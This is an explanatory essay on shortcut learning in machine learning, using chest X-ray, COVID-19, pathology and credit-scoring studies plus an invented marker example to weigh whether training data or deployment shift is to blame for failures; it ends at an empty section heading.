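# Shortcut learning as a latent training fault that distribution shift reveals

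## What shortcut learning is and why ordinary tests miss it

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model comes to rely on a cue that predicts the right answer in its data but has no lasting connection to that answer. The model does well in testing, sometimes very well, and then makes many mistakes in conditions where the cue no longer holds. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups under this name a wide range of failures in image recognition, language processing, robotics and automated hiring. In one case, a model detected pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could then guess reasonably well from that hospital's usual share of pneumonia patients.

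The problem is older than computers. Clever Hans, a horse that performed across Germany in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was reacting to the questioner's involuntary movements. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not.

When a model fails in this way, its developers, its users and sometimes regulators want to know what went wrong. The answer determines whether effort goes into data curation (choosing, balancing, cleaning or adding data before release) or deployment monitoring (checking the inputs, outputs or outcomes of a model in use to catch failures and act on them).

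### Shortcuts, spurious correlations and stable features

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the development data by using a cue irrelevant to the intended task. Development data is all the data developers use to train, tune and test a model before release.

A spurious correlation is an association between such a cue and the correct answer. It is a property of the data, and it becomes a shortcut only when a model relies on it. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, illustrate the distinction with photographs of birds. Most waterbirds in such photographs have water behind them, but a model takes a shortcut only if it classifies them by the water instead of the bird. Some spurious correlations, like this one, exist in the world. Others arise in data collection, for example if a photographer's signature appears only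 on the waterbird pictures.

Definitions differ on whether a rule must fail to count as a shortcut, which matters for assigning blame. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. Steinmann and colleagues require only that the model rely on the rule, so by their definition a model can contain a shortcut for years without visible harm. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still have no unified formal definition.

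Calling a cue "irrelevant" is also a judgement. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither thing causes the other. Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that such a correlation can still be dependable. For example, the moon governs both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so one can predict the other quite well. Very few of the machine-learning papers they surveyed relied on causal definitions. Researchers instead asked whether a cue was relevant to the task, whether it would hold on new data, whether a human would use it, or whether using it would do harm. A cue can meet one of these criteria and fail another. Relevance also depends on the task, since someone sorting the bird photographs by habitat would treat the water as the relevant cue and the plumage as the distraction.

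A stable feature is one whose relation to the correct answer stays the same across the settings considered. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, use the example of skin cancer. Doctors often draw on the skin near a suspicious spot, and the ink appears in the photograph. The disease affects how the spot looks, while marking habits differ between clinics, so the spot's appearance is a stable feature and the ink is not. Stability depends on which settings are considered, so a feature that is stable across two hospitals may not be stable at a third with different imaging equipment.

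### Why a test from the same source gives the shortcut full marks

Developers usually shuffle their data, split it at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. The split protects against overfitting, in which a model fits peculiarities of its training examples and fails on new examples of the same kind. It doesn't protect against shortcuts, because shuffling spreads every cue evenly over both parts. A cue that predicts the answer in the training set therefore predicts it just as well in the test set.

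Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its performance fell to chance, because it had learned to go by position instead of shape. At least three rules solve the original task: going by shape, going by position, and counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three pass a test on pictures from the same source, and adding more pictures from that source would not show which rule the network had learned.

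The problem is worse when the irrelevant cue predicts the answer better than the relevant features do, because a model that relies on the cue then scores higher on the test. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) measured such a case in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*. Their models use 59 features that summarise a numerical problem to predict how often one search algorithm will beat another on it. Both algorithms compare points only by which has the lower value, not by how much lower it is. Stretching the scale of the values while keeping their order therefore does not change how either algorithm behaves, but it changes 23 of the 59 features.

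On test problems from the same source as the training problems, a model with all the features reached an R² of 0.85. (R² measures how much of the variation the predictions account for, and 1 is perfect.) A model restricted to the 36 unaffected features reached 0.45. After the stretching, the full model dropped to 0.23 and the restricted model stayed at 0.45. With four more random stretchings, the full model scored between −0.04 and 0.13. Someone comparing the models on ordinary test problems would have chosen the full model, even though part of its lead came from information that the algorithms ignore. This is evidence that the reversal can happen, but it doesn't show how often. The result covers one pair of algorithms on one set of benchmark functions, and the comparison became inconclusive when the researchers also resampled the functions.

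A test can distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule only if it includes cases where the cue and the correct answer no longer go together. An external test, which uses data from a source not used in development, will include such cases if the cue happens to behave differently there. Researchers can also break the link on purpose. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) studies robot-control models that receive an instruction in words and a camera image. In its ordinary tests, each instruction appears with the same irrelevant visual cue as in training. In its harder tests, the instruction appears with a cue that accompanied a different instruction in training, and the researchers count how often the robot attempts the task associated with the cue instead of the one it was instructed to do.

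### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is any statistical difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, describe it as a change in the joint probability P(x, y), where x is the input and y the correct answer. That probability is the product of two factors, either of which can change: P(x), how often each input occurs, and P(y | x), how likely each answer is for a given input.

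In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each answer for a given input stays the same. Butler and colleagues give the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on older ones. In a concept shift, the probability of each answer for a given input changes, as when a new treatment protocol alters what happens to patients with the same characteristics. Strict definitions of concept shift also require the mix of inputs to stay constant. Butler and colleagues report that in healthcare several components usually change at once, so a wider definition without this requirement is more useful in practice.

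The kind of shift can depend on what counts as the input, x. If x is the whole photograph, moving from farm pictures to beach pictures is a covariate shift, because a photograph of a cow on a beach is still a photograph of a cow. If x is only the background, the same move is a concept shift, because the background has become a poorer guide to the animal. A model that relies only on the background therefore faces a concept shift, even if its images contain other information.

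Not every shift exposes a shortcut. If the patients are older but the irrelevant cue is still correlated with the diagnosis, a model that relies on the cue may perform as well as before. A failure after a shift can also have other causes, such as a new scanner that blurs the signs a doctor would look for.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study computer reliability have terms for defects that do no harm until something triggers them. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell define three of these terms in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*. A fault is the cause of an error. An error is the part of a system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A failure is an event in which the system's service departs from correct service. In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie calls the step from fault to error activation, and uses propagation for the process that carries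 the error through the system until users experience a failure.

A fault that has not yet produced an error is dormant. The standard example is a programmer's mistake, a wrong instruction that may sit in the software for years until an input makes the computer execute it. In shortcut learning, the rule the model has learned corresponds to the wrong instruction, and a case in which the cue and the answer disagree corresponds to the input that triggers it.

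Calling a shortcut a dormant fault does not settle the question of blame, because the label already depends on a judgement about where the explanation should end. Avižienis and colleagues deliberately define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error". Every cause has a further cause (why did the programmer make the mistake?), and they say that the concept of a fault serves to stop the regress. Where it stops depends on who is looking, and a maintenance engineer, a developer and a semiconductor physicist may each name a different cause for the same error. The scheme also includes external faults, which come from outside the system, and specification faults, where a system does what an inadequate specification requires.

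### The marker example

In an invented example, two models read chest X-rays for one lung disease. In both the hospitals where the models are developed and those that later use them, half the patients are ill and half the images carry a small marker. In the development hospitals, the marker appears mostly on images of ill patients, perhaps because the ward with the sickest patients has its own X-ray machine. In the hospitals that later use the models, staff place markers regardless of illness. Visible signs of disease in the lungs match the diagnosis equally often in both groups of hospitals. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the marker and these signs are independent. Model A calls a patient ill when the image carries a marker, and model B does so when the image shows signs of disease.

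| | Development | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 50% | 50% |
| Images with a marker | 50% | 50% |
| Marker agrees with diagnosis | 95% | 50% |
| Lung findings agree with diagnosis | 85% | 85% |
| Accuracy of model A (marker) | 95% | 50% |
| Accuracy of model B (findings) | 85% | 85% |

On the development data, a model that combines the two cues cannot beat both A and B. There are only four combinations of cues, and the best possible classifier chooses the answer more likely to be right for each one.

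| What the image shows | Share of development images | Chance of illness, development | Chance of illness, in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker and findings | 40.75% | 99.1% | 85% |
| Marker, no findings | 9.25% | 77.0% | 15% |
| Findings, no marker | 9.25% | 23.0% | 85% |
| Neither | 40.75% | 0.9% | 15% |

The second row covers images with a marker but no findings. In development, 14.25% of ill patients (0.95 × 0.15) and 4.25% of healthy patients (0.05 × 0.85) have such an image. Ill and healthy patients are equally common, so the chance of illness given such an image is 14.25 / (14.25 + 4.25), or about 77%. Whatever the findings, illness in development is more likely than not when there is a marker and less likely than not when there isn't. The best classifier in development is therefore model A, which ignores the findings, and no rule based on these two cues can exceed 95% accuracy. In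 use, the chance of illness depends only on the findings, so the best classifier is model B.

Ordinary model selection keeps the model with the highest score on held-out development data, so it will almost always pick A. On 200 test images, A's lead over B averages 20 correct answers, with a standard deviation of about 6. A larger test set from the same hospitals makes the wrong choice even more likely.

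The result depends on the numbers. Suppose the images contained a second, independent finding that was also right 85% of the time. When the two findings agreed with each other but contradicted the marker, they would outweigh it, with odds of about 32 to 1 against the marker's 19 to 1, so the best classifier would no longer rely on the marker alone. Even in the original case, a model that reports probabilities would benefit from using the finding, because the marker is right 99% of the time when the finding agrees with it and 77% when it doesn't. Real images contain many cues, and a real model may well rely on a mixture of them.

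The example has the same structure as a standard test case in the research literature. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes handwritten digits coloured red or green, where colour predicts the label better than the digit's shape does. Ordinary training produced a model with high accuracy on the training data but below-chance accuracy on test data in which the link between colour and label was reversed. An ideal rule based on shape would have scored 75% on both. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the problem to a label and two bits of input, much like the marker and the findings. The marker example is milder because the link disappears instead of reversing.

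Moreno-Torres and colleagues would call the change at the hospitals a concept shift, because the share of ill patients is constant but images of ill and healthy patients no longer differ in the way they did. In the reliability engineers' terms, model A's rule may be a dormant fault, and a marker on a healthy patient's image is one of the inputs that activate it. The fault had already produced a wrong answer in one development case out of twenty, but model B was wrong in three out of twenty, so the developers had no reason to suspect a fault in model A from the scores.

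Model A loses 45 points of accuracy between development and use, and it is hard to say whether that loss can be divided between the model and the shift. One could blame the training data, because a learner would have gained nothing by using the marker if the marker had had no link with illness in the training images. One could also blame the change in conditions, because model A was the best classifier possible for the hospitals where its developers built and tested it, and it failed only where markers followed a different practice. Finally, one could blame the learning method and its tests, because the lung findings were in the data all along and the developers chose a procedure that measured only same-source accuracy.

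## The view that the training data is at fault

A model follows the same rule in use as it did at the end of development. In the marker example, model A relies on the marker in both settings. Those who blame the training data argue from this that the defect already existed at release, that it came from how the images were collected, and that it would have shown up at any hospital where markers are unrelated to illness.

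Better data alone would have prevented the failure. If the marker had not been linked to illness in the development images, model A would have scored 50% and model B 85%, so the same developers, using the same test, would have released model B.

Real datasets differ in many ways at once, and nobody knows beforehand which cue a model will pick up. The evidence for this view therefore comes mainly from studies in which researchers compared or altered training sets and then tested the models on other data.

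### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, built the pneumonia detector that could recognise a hospital by its metal token. They used 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 1.2% at the NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana. They trained a standard type of image-recognition network on the NIH images, on the Mount Sinai images, or on both, and kept the Indiana images for an external test.

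They scored the models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

On the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai test images, a rule based only on an image's source, which ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, reached an AUC of 0.861. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia images in the two collections, and the NIH supplied about 80% of the images without pneumonia. Because the rule has only two possible scores, its AUC is the average of those two shares, or roughly 0.86.

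The network trained on both hospitals' images scored 0.931 on the pooled test set and 0.815 in Indiana. The 0.931 overstates how well it performed within either hospital. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, about the same as networks trained separately at each site (0.802 and 0.750). Much of the pooled score came from ranking one hospital's patients above the other's. In Indiana, the pooled network scored higher than either single-hospital network, so its drop from 0.931 to 0.815 reflects an inflated test result more than a loss of skill. This still supports the view that the data is at fault, since the pooled data distorted the test as well as the training.

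A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. The tokens helped, but cropping them out would not have solved the problem, because many other parts of the image also identified the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

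Zech and colleagues give two likely causes for the difference in pneumonia rates. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images from the radiologists' reports was also more liberal, counting pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. The researchers lacked the patient details to say how much each cause contributed, but both concern how the dataset was assembled.

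### An experiment that changed only the training data

Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and record-keeping, so a comparison between them can't show which difference matters. Zech and colleagues therefore built five artificial cohorts, each with 10,000 NIH patients and 10,000 Mount Sinai patients. In every cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and it was equally common in men and women. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the two hospitals varied. They trained a network on each cohort, then tested it on held-out images from the same cohort and on the Indiana images.

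| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUC, same cohort | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the internal and external scores were almost the same. When the rates differed, the internal score rose and the external score, from Indiana, fell, whichever hospital had more pneumonia. This comes close to a causal test because the researchers set the rates themselves and kept the network, training procedure, number of patients and outside hospital the same. A peculiarity of Mount Sinai's images can't explain the result, since the gap also opened when the NIH had the higher rate.

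The experiment has two limitations. In the last cohort, about 990 of the 1,000 pneumonia patients came from Mount Sinai, so the network saw hardly any examples of the disease from the NIH. This narrower range of examples may explain part of the lower score in Indiana. The experiment also used the same learning method for every cohort, so it shows that changing the data can open or close the gap, but it doesn't rule out that the method contributed. A method that ignored hospital cues might have produced no gap in any cohort.

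The external results are also imprecise, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence intervals for the Indiana score overlap, running from 0.645 to 0.819 in the balanced cohort and from 0.552 to 0.730 in the last one. The evidence that unequal rates inflate the internal score is much firmer, because the intervals there, 0.707 to 0.772 and 0.885 to 0.914, do not overlap. Finally, the networks were tested on a simulated screening task, not used in a clinic, and they were not given the medical history that a doctor would consider before diagnosing pneumonia.

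### COVID-19 detectors built from separate sources

Each hospital in Zech's study supplied both ill and healthy patients. The developers of many early COVID-19 detectors instead took all the positive images from one source and all the negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicted the diagnosis perfectly, as the marker in the marker example would if it agreed with the diagnosis 100% of the time.

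DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such detectors from published descriptions. The positive images were 408 X-rays from 262 patients, which an online repository had collected from figures in scientific papers and other web sources. The negative images were the 112,120 X-rays from the NIH. The models did very well on held-out images from these two sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain.

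To find the cues, the researchers mapped which parts of each image most influenced the output. The lungs sometimes stood out, but so did the markers for left and right, arrows and other annotations, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. Editing images to swap the markers or move the shoulders shifted the predictions far more than random edits of the same size did.

DeGrave and colleagues also tested whether the size of the network caused the gap, and found the same gap in simpler models. They considered a concept shift as well, because images in published papers probably show clearer signs of disease than images labelled by a laboratory test. The gap remained when they relabelled the Spanish images so that only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive.

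One of their results complicates the case for better data. They trained more models only on the Spanish images, where positives and negatives came from the same region and a single research team had published both. These models also did well on internal tests and badly on the other dataset. The positives and negatives were more closely matched, but far from completely, because the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two collections covered different periods. Janizek told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that new architectures had a limited effect and better data had a sizable one. He and DeGrave recommended that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative images.

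*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) compared a dataset of that kind with COVIDx, a public collection of similar size. The first dataset came from Henry Ford Health, a US hospital system, and its positive and negative images were from the same hospitals and months. A model trained on COVIDx scored an AUC of 1.00 internally and between 0.57 and 0.61 on three outside datasets. The model trained on the Henry Ford images scored 0.78 internally and between 0.75 and 0.79 on the same outside datasets. As in the marker example, someone choosing by internal score would have picked the model that did worse on outside data.

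Zhang and colleagues also found a defect in COVIDx without using a COVID-19 model. They took X-rays with no abnormal findings, altered the sharpness or contrast of half of them, and trained networks to tell the altered images from the rest. Although these networks had never seen a case of COVID-19, they separated positive from negative patients in COVIDx with an AUC of 0.84 using sharpness and 0.81 using contrast. They stayed close to chance on the three outside datasets. The spurious correlation was therefore measurable in the images themselves. However, the comparison between the two COVID-19 models is less controlled than Zech's experiment, because the collections also differed in their patients and in how the image files were processed.

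### What studies from 2025 and 2026 add

More recent work confirms that medical images carry strong traces of their source, but it is less clear that the training data alone explains the failures. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained seven types of network on each of four large chest X-ray datasets and tested them on all four. Another network could tell almost perfectly which dataset an image came from. Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the drop in performance depended more on the pair of training and test datasets than on the network, and that the datasets' characteristics are the main cause of failure.

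Their figures can be read more cautiously. All seven networks trained on PadChest, the Spanish dataset, had an internal AUC of at least 0.92. Their AUC fell to between 0.53 and 0.65 on CheXpert, from Stanford, but only to about 0.81 to 0.83 on the NIH images. The training data was the same in both cases, so the size of the drop depended on the test dataset. The choice of network also mattered a great deal for some pairs of training and test datasets. Among networks trained on CheXpert and tested on PadChest, one scored 0.88 and another 0.54. Each network was trained with only one random seed, so some of that difference may be luck.

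Rafferty and Rajan also found a fault in the data unrelated to shortcuts. Two radiologists each reviewed 120 images from CheXpert and 120 from MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from Boston, and agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels in either dataset. Some of the disagreement reflects how hard the images are to read, since the radiologists also differed from each other in about a fifth of cases. But if labels are this unreliable, and in different ways at different hospitals, a model's score can fall on a new dataset even if the model has learned no shortcut.

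Pathology foundation models are large networks that developers train on huge collections of tissue slides, usually without diagnoses, and others then adapt to particular tasks. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 of them on tissue from 34 medical centres and found that all were sensitive to technical differences between centres. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the authors work, the hospital of origin could be identified from the models' internal features with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a model built on such features confidently classified a malignant sample as normal because it had associated the sample's hospital with healthy tissue.

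If the foundation models' first round of training included no diagnoses, a link between hospital and diagnosis can't have caused them to record the hospital. Kömen and colleagues point to the training method, which is designed to capture any difference between images, including differences in staining and scanning. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025), a study of the same kind of model, reports that hospital information can harm results when it correlates with the labels in the data used for the final task. It is therefore reasonable to blame that data for a model's reliance on hospital information, but not for the model having recorded it in the first place.

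### Spurious correlations in a faithful sample

The cases so far involve badly assembled datasets, but the main objection to the data view is that a careful collector can end up with the same problem. Steinmann and colleagues call a spurious correlation sampling-induced if data collection created it, like the photographer's signature on the waterbird pictures, and world-induced if it also exists in the world, like the water behind the birds. Even a perfectly representative sample contains world-induced correlations.

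The COVID-19 detectors relied on sampling-induced correlations. Outside those datasets, the style of a left-right marker does not indicate who has the virus. The link between chest drains and collapsed lungs is world-induced, because doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain to let the air out. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier network that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. In their own tests of a newer model, the gap was much smaller (0.840 with drains and 0.812 without), and they warn that some drain labels were wrong.

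The objection is that nothing is wrong with the data if the drains are really there. The images are genuine, and their proportions match the hospital's records. The fault must then lie in what the developers asked the model to learn or in where they used it.

The distinction is less firm than the objection requires, because it depends on what counts as "the world". Pneumonia was more common among Mount Sinai's inpatients than among the NIH's patients, so a faithful sample of those two hospitals would include the difference. But the same images are a badly skewed sample of hospitals in general. The marker example is ambiguous in the same way. If the ward with the sickest patients has its own X-ray machine, the link between marker and illness is real in the development hospitals, and it looks like a sampling error only if the data was meant to represent other hospitals.

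A better defence of the data view is that data can be faithful to the world and still unfit for the task. A tool for detecting collapsed lungs is most useful before anyone has treated the patient, so even accurate images of treated patients are the wrong material for training it. In the NIH test images that Pedersen and colleagues used, 63% of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain. Zech and colleagues warn that in an emergency department, a model that relies on drains could miss new patients because nobody has treated them yet. They add that a model relying on common medical practice in this way may even perform well at other hospitals and still be of little clinical use.

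Some evidence suggests that less faithful data can serve the purpose better. In Zech's experiment, the cohort with equal pneumonia rates misrepresented both hospitals, but it was the only one whose internal score was a good guide to performance in Indiana. *RoentMod* (2025) goes further by altering the images. It introduces a tool that adds a chosen disease finding to a real chest X-ray, because models may detect one disease from signs of another that often accompanies it. Training on a mixture of real and edited images reduced this shortcut and improved results both internally and on two outside datasets.

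This reply changes the data view. Fitness depends on a purpose, so the fault now lies in the match between the images and their intended use, which the reliability engineers might class as a specification fault. The view also becomes hard to refute, since one can describe almost any failure afterwards as a sign that the data was unfit. It is most useful when someone could have checked the data's fitness before release. Anyone who read how the early COVID-19 datasets were put together could see that the ill and healthy patients came from different places. To see the problem with the chest drains, a developer would also have needed to know that doctors would use the tool before treatment, which inspecting the images could not have revealed.

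## The view that the change in deployment is at fault

Those who blame deployment agree with those who blame the training data that a model follows the same rule before and after its accuracy drops, but they conclude that whatever went wrong must have happened outside the model. They argue that a developer fits a model to a particular population, and that a cue that really predicts the answer in that population is legitimate evidence. In their view, failure begins only when someone changes the population, the equipment or the way people work, or moves the model elsewhere.

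In the marker example, model A correctly diagnoses 95 of every 100 patients in the development hospitals, and model B correctly diagnoses 85. If the model were only ever used in those hospitals, a developer who rejected A because markers have nothing to do with lungs would accept ten more wrong diagnoses per 100 patients.

### The case for models that work in one place

Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) argue in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* that medicine worries too much about whether a model works everywhere. They imagine a large specialist hospital that builds a model to identify patients at high risk of a contagious infection. A study there finds that the model helps staff prevent outbreaks. A rural partner hospital then adopts it and gets poor results, because the specialist hospital has a policy governing antibiotic use and the rural one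 doesn't. Futoma and colleagues see no reason for the specialist hospital to stop using the model, since its own patients still benefit.

They also describe a trade-off in which a model that has to work everywhere gives up some accuracy in each place, because information about local practice often predicts outcomes well. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, a 2026 study of intensive care outcomes, reports that simpler models trained only on a hospital's own data often beat complex models trained elsewhere. But the simpler models also transferred better between hospitals, so local accuracy and wide usefulness don't always conflict.

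How far a model should transfer may depend on its inputs. In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, says that models based on biology alone should work the same way for everyone, but that requiring this of every model is a mistake. Many models also use information about how a hospital delivers care, such as when staff order tests, and these practices differ between hospitals for good reasons.

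Futoma and colleagues do not accept every predictive cue, however. They want developers to ask whether a model is right for the right reasons, and mention a known case in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than those without, because they received more intensive care. If a hospital used this correlation to decide who needed intensive care, it would withdraw the treatment that had kept those patients alive. A cue can therefore be valid in the development population and still be unsafe to act on there.

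### Kinds of change and who should watch for them

Futoma and colleagues list six threats to a model's performance:

- changes in medical practice over time
- differences in practice between health systems
- differences in patients' demographics
- differences in patients' genes or in the form their disease takes
- differences in the hardware and software that capture the data
- differences in environmental, social, political or cultural conditions

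Most of these are differences between places, which can exist even if nothing has changed. This matters for blame because a hospital can be expected to notice a change in its own practice more easily than a difference from a hospital it has never seen.

In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues turn a similar list into a checklist for hospitals. They divide the duties between frontline clinicians and a committee that governs the hospital's AI systems. The table gives one example from each of their three groups.

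| Kind of change | Example | Committee's task | Clinicians' task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | The hospital adopts a new edition of the diagnostic codes | Flag IT changes that affect the model's inputs | Report changes in record-keeping that IT staff may miss |
| Population and setting | Statins alter patients' risk of heart disease | Monitor accuracy and whether predicted risks match actual rates | Report models that start to over- or underestimate risk |
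| Behaviour | Payment rules lead hospitals to record sepsis more often | Ask about coming changes in coding | Report models that depend on diagnostic codes |

Clinicians should also notice when a model's predictions conflict with their judgement, and consider whether their practice is unusual or has recently changed. The committee should make it easy to report concerns, tell staff what happened to their reports, and have models retrained or switched off when necessary. The University of Michigan's hospital, for example, switched off a sepsis alert in April 2020.

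Some of the checklist's examples would support the data view equally well. They include a hip-fracture model that relied on particular scanners and technicians, a skin-lesion model affected by surgical ink, and a chest X-ray model that did poorly at hospitals with different rates and types of pneumonia. Finlayson and colleagues define dataset shift as underperformance caused by a mismatch between the data a model was developed on and the data it is used on. Calling a failure dataset shift therefore doesn't establish which of the two datasets was at fault, though it does draw attention to what the hospital can do about the failure.

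### Repeated local validation

If a model's performance depends on local conditions, it makes sense to test it locally. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *All models are local*, propose doing so before every deployment and at regular intervals afterwards. They object to relying on an external test because its result applies only to one population, in one facility, during one period. Nobody has a validated measure of how similar two patient populations are, and even hospitals with similar patients may differ in their equipment and routines.

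Under their proposal, a hospital first tests the model on its own past records. It then runs the model in "silent mode", comparing the predictions with patients' actual outcomes but not using them to guide care. The hospital can tune the model on these results before clinicians start using it, and repeat the tests later. Youssef and colleagues would be suspicious of a model that predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because patients and care differ so much between those cities.

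*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) adds that an evaluation must match the stage of care in which a model will be used, as well as the hospital. It cites a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models given only administrative data and records of staff activity came close to published results for models using full records. Tests and consultations are informative because they reflect what clinicians already suspect. A model that uses them may be suitable for ranking patients by risk once an investigation is under way, but may fail as an early warning because the informative tests have not yet been ordered. The same cue can therefore be a shortcut early in a patient's care and legitimate evidence later, even within one hospital.

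Local testing is now part of mainstream guidance in the United States. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, discuss recommendations from the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI. These call for validation on local patients before deployment and continuous monitoring afterwards. Palmieri and colleagues doubt that many hospitals can comply. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. Among hospitals using AI, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Palmieri and colleagues also question whether thousands of hospitals should each repeat work that one competent body could do once.

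Local validation, like an ordinary test, can miss a shortcut that still works in the data being tested. In the development hospitals, model A would score 95% in every round of local validation as long as the marker remained linked to illness. Local validation would catch the problem at a hospital where the marker had never been informative, but it gives no warning that a cue is about to stop working.

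Futoma's imagined hospitals also suggest a reason to keep external tests. The specialist hospital is supposed to update its model if it ever drops its antibiotic policy, but it can do this only if someone knows that the model depends on the policy. In the story, people discover this dependence by investigating the model's failure at the rural hospital. A failure elsewhere can therefore show which conditions a model needs, even when the model works in local tests.

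### Credit scoring

Banks have long treated this kind of decay as normal. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, reports that lenders update their rules for predicting defaults every few months because their customers change. He illustrates this with 92,258 personal loans that a large UK bank made between 1993 and 1997. A rule built on data from just before this period made more mistakes over time. Its coefficients were fixed, so Hand attributes the growing error to changes in the customers.

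Hand's second experiment gives less support to the view that the change in deployment is solely at fault. He trained a simple linear rule and a more complex decision tree on half of the first 5,000 customers, then applied both to later ones. The tree did better at first, but its advantage began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for two years, so a bank that waited for all the outcomes before building its model would have started using it at about that point. Both rules faced the same change in customers, and Hand attributes the tree's shrinking advantage to its reliance on finer details of the original population. The loss would not have occurred without the change in population, but its size also depended on the choice of model.

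In a newer study, *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained three types of model on loans made through the online lender LendingClub in 2013 and tested them on loans from 2016, when the default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. The models ranked borrowers about as well as before, with AUCs between 0.62 and 0.66, and models trained on 2016 loans did only slightly better. But the predicted probabilities now differed from the actual default rates by an average of 7 to 8 percentage points. A single correction to each model's predictions, based on the 2016 default rate, reduced that gap to between 0.5 and 3 points.

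This looks like a case where the model was sound and the population changed. The models' ranking of borrowers by risk remained useful, although an AUC near 0.65 means it was never very strong. But Shoeibi and colleagues could not establish why the default rate rose. The dataset contains only loans with a settled outcome and doesn't record their terms, so the rise may reflect a change in the borrowers, in how loans entered the data, or both.

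Even when the cause is known, people can disagree on what to call it. Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, simulated a loan portfolio in which the share of a high-risk group rose from 35% to 75%. The KS statistic, which measures how well scores separate good borrowers from bad ones, fell from 51.3% to 21.5%, although the model had not changed. When Wang reweighted the old borrowers to resemble the new ones, the KS was 20.7%, so the new mix explained the whole drop. Wang classes whatever such adjustments cannot explain as model-related, including cases in which the link between a borrower's characteristics and default has changed. Hand's term "population drift" seems to cover those cases too. A validator using Wang's scheme could therefore attribute a decline to the model when Hand would attribute it to a change in the population.

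### Where the argument holds and where it fails

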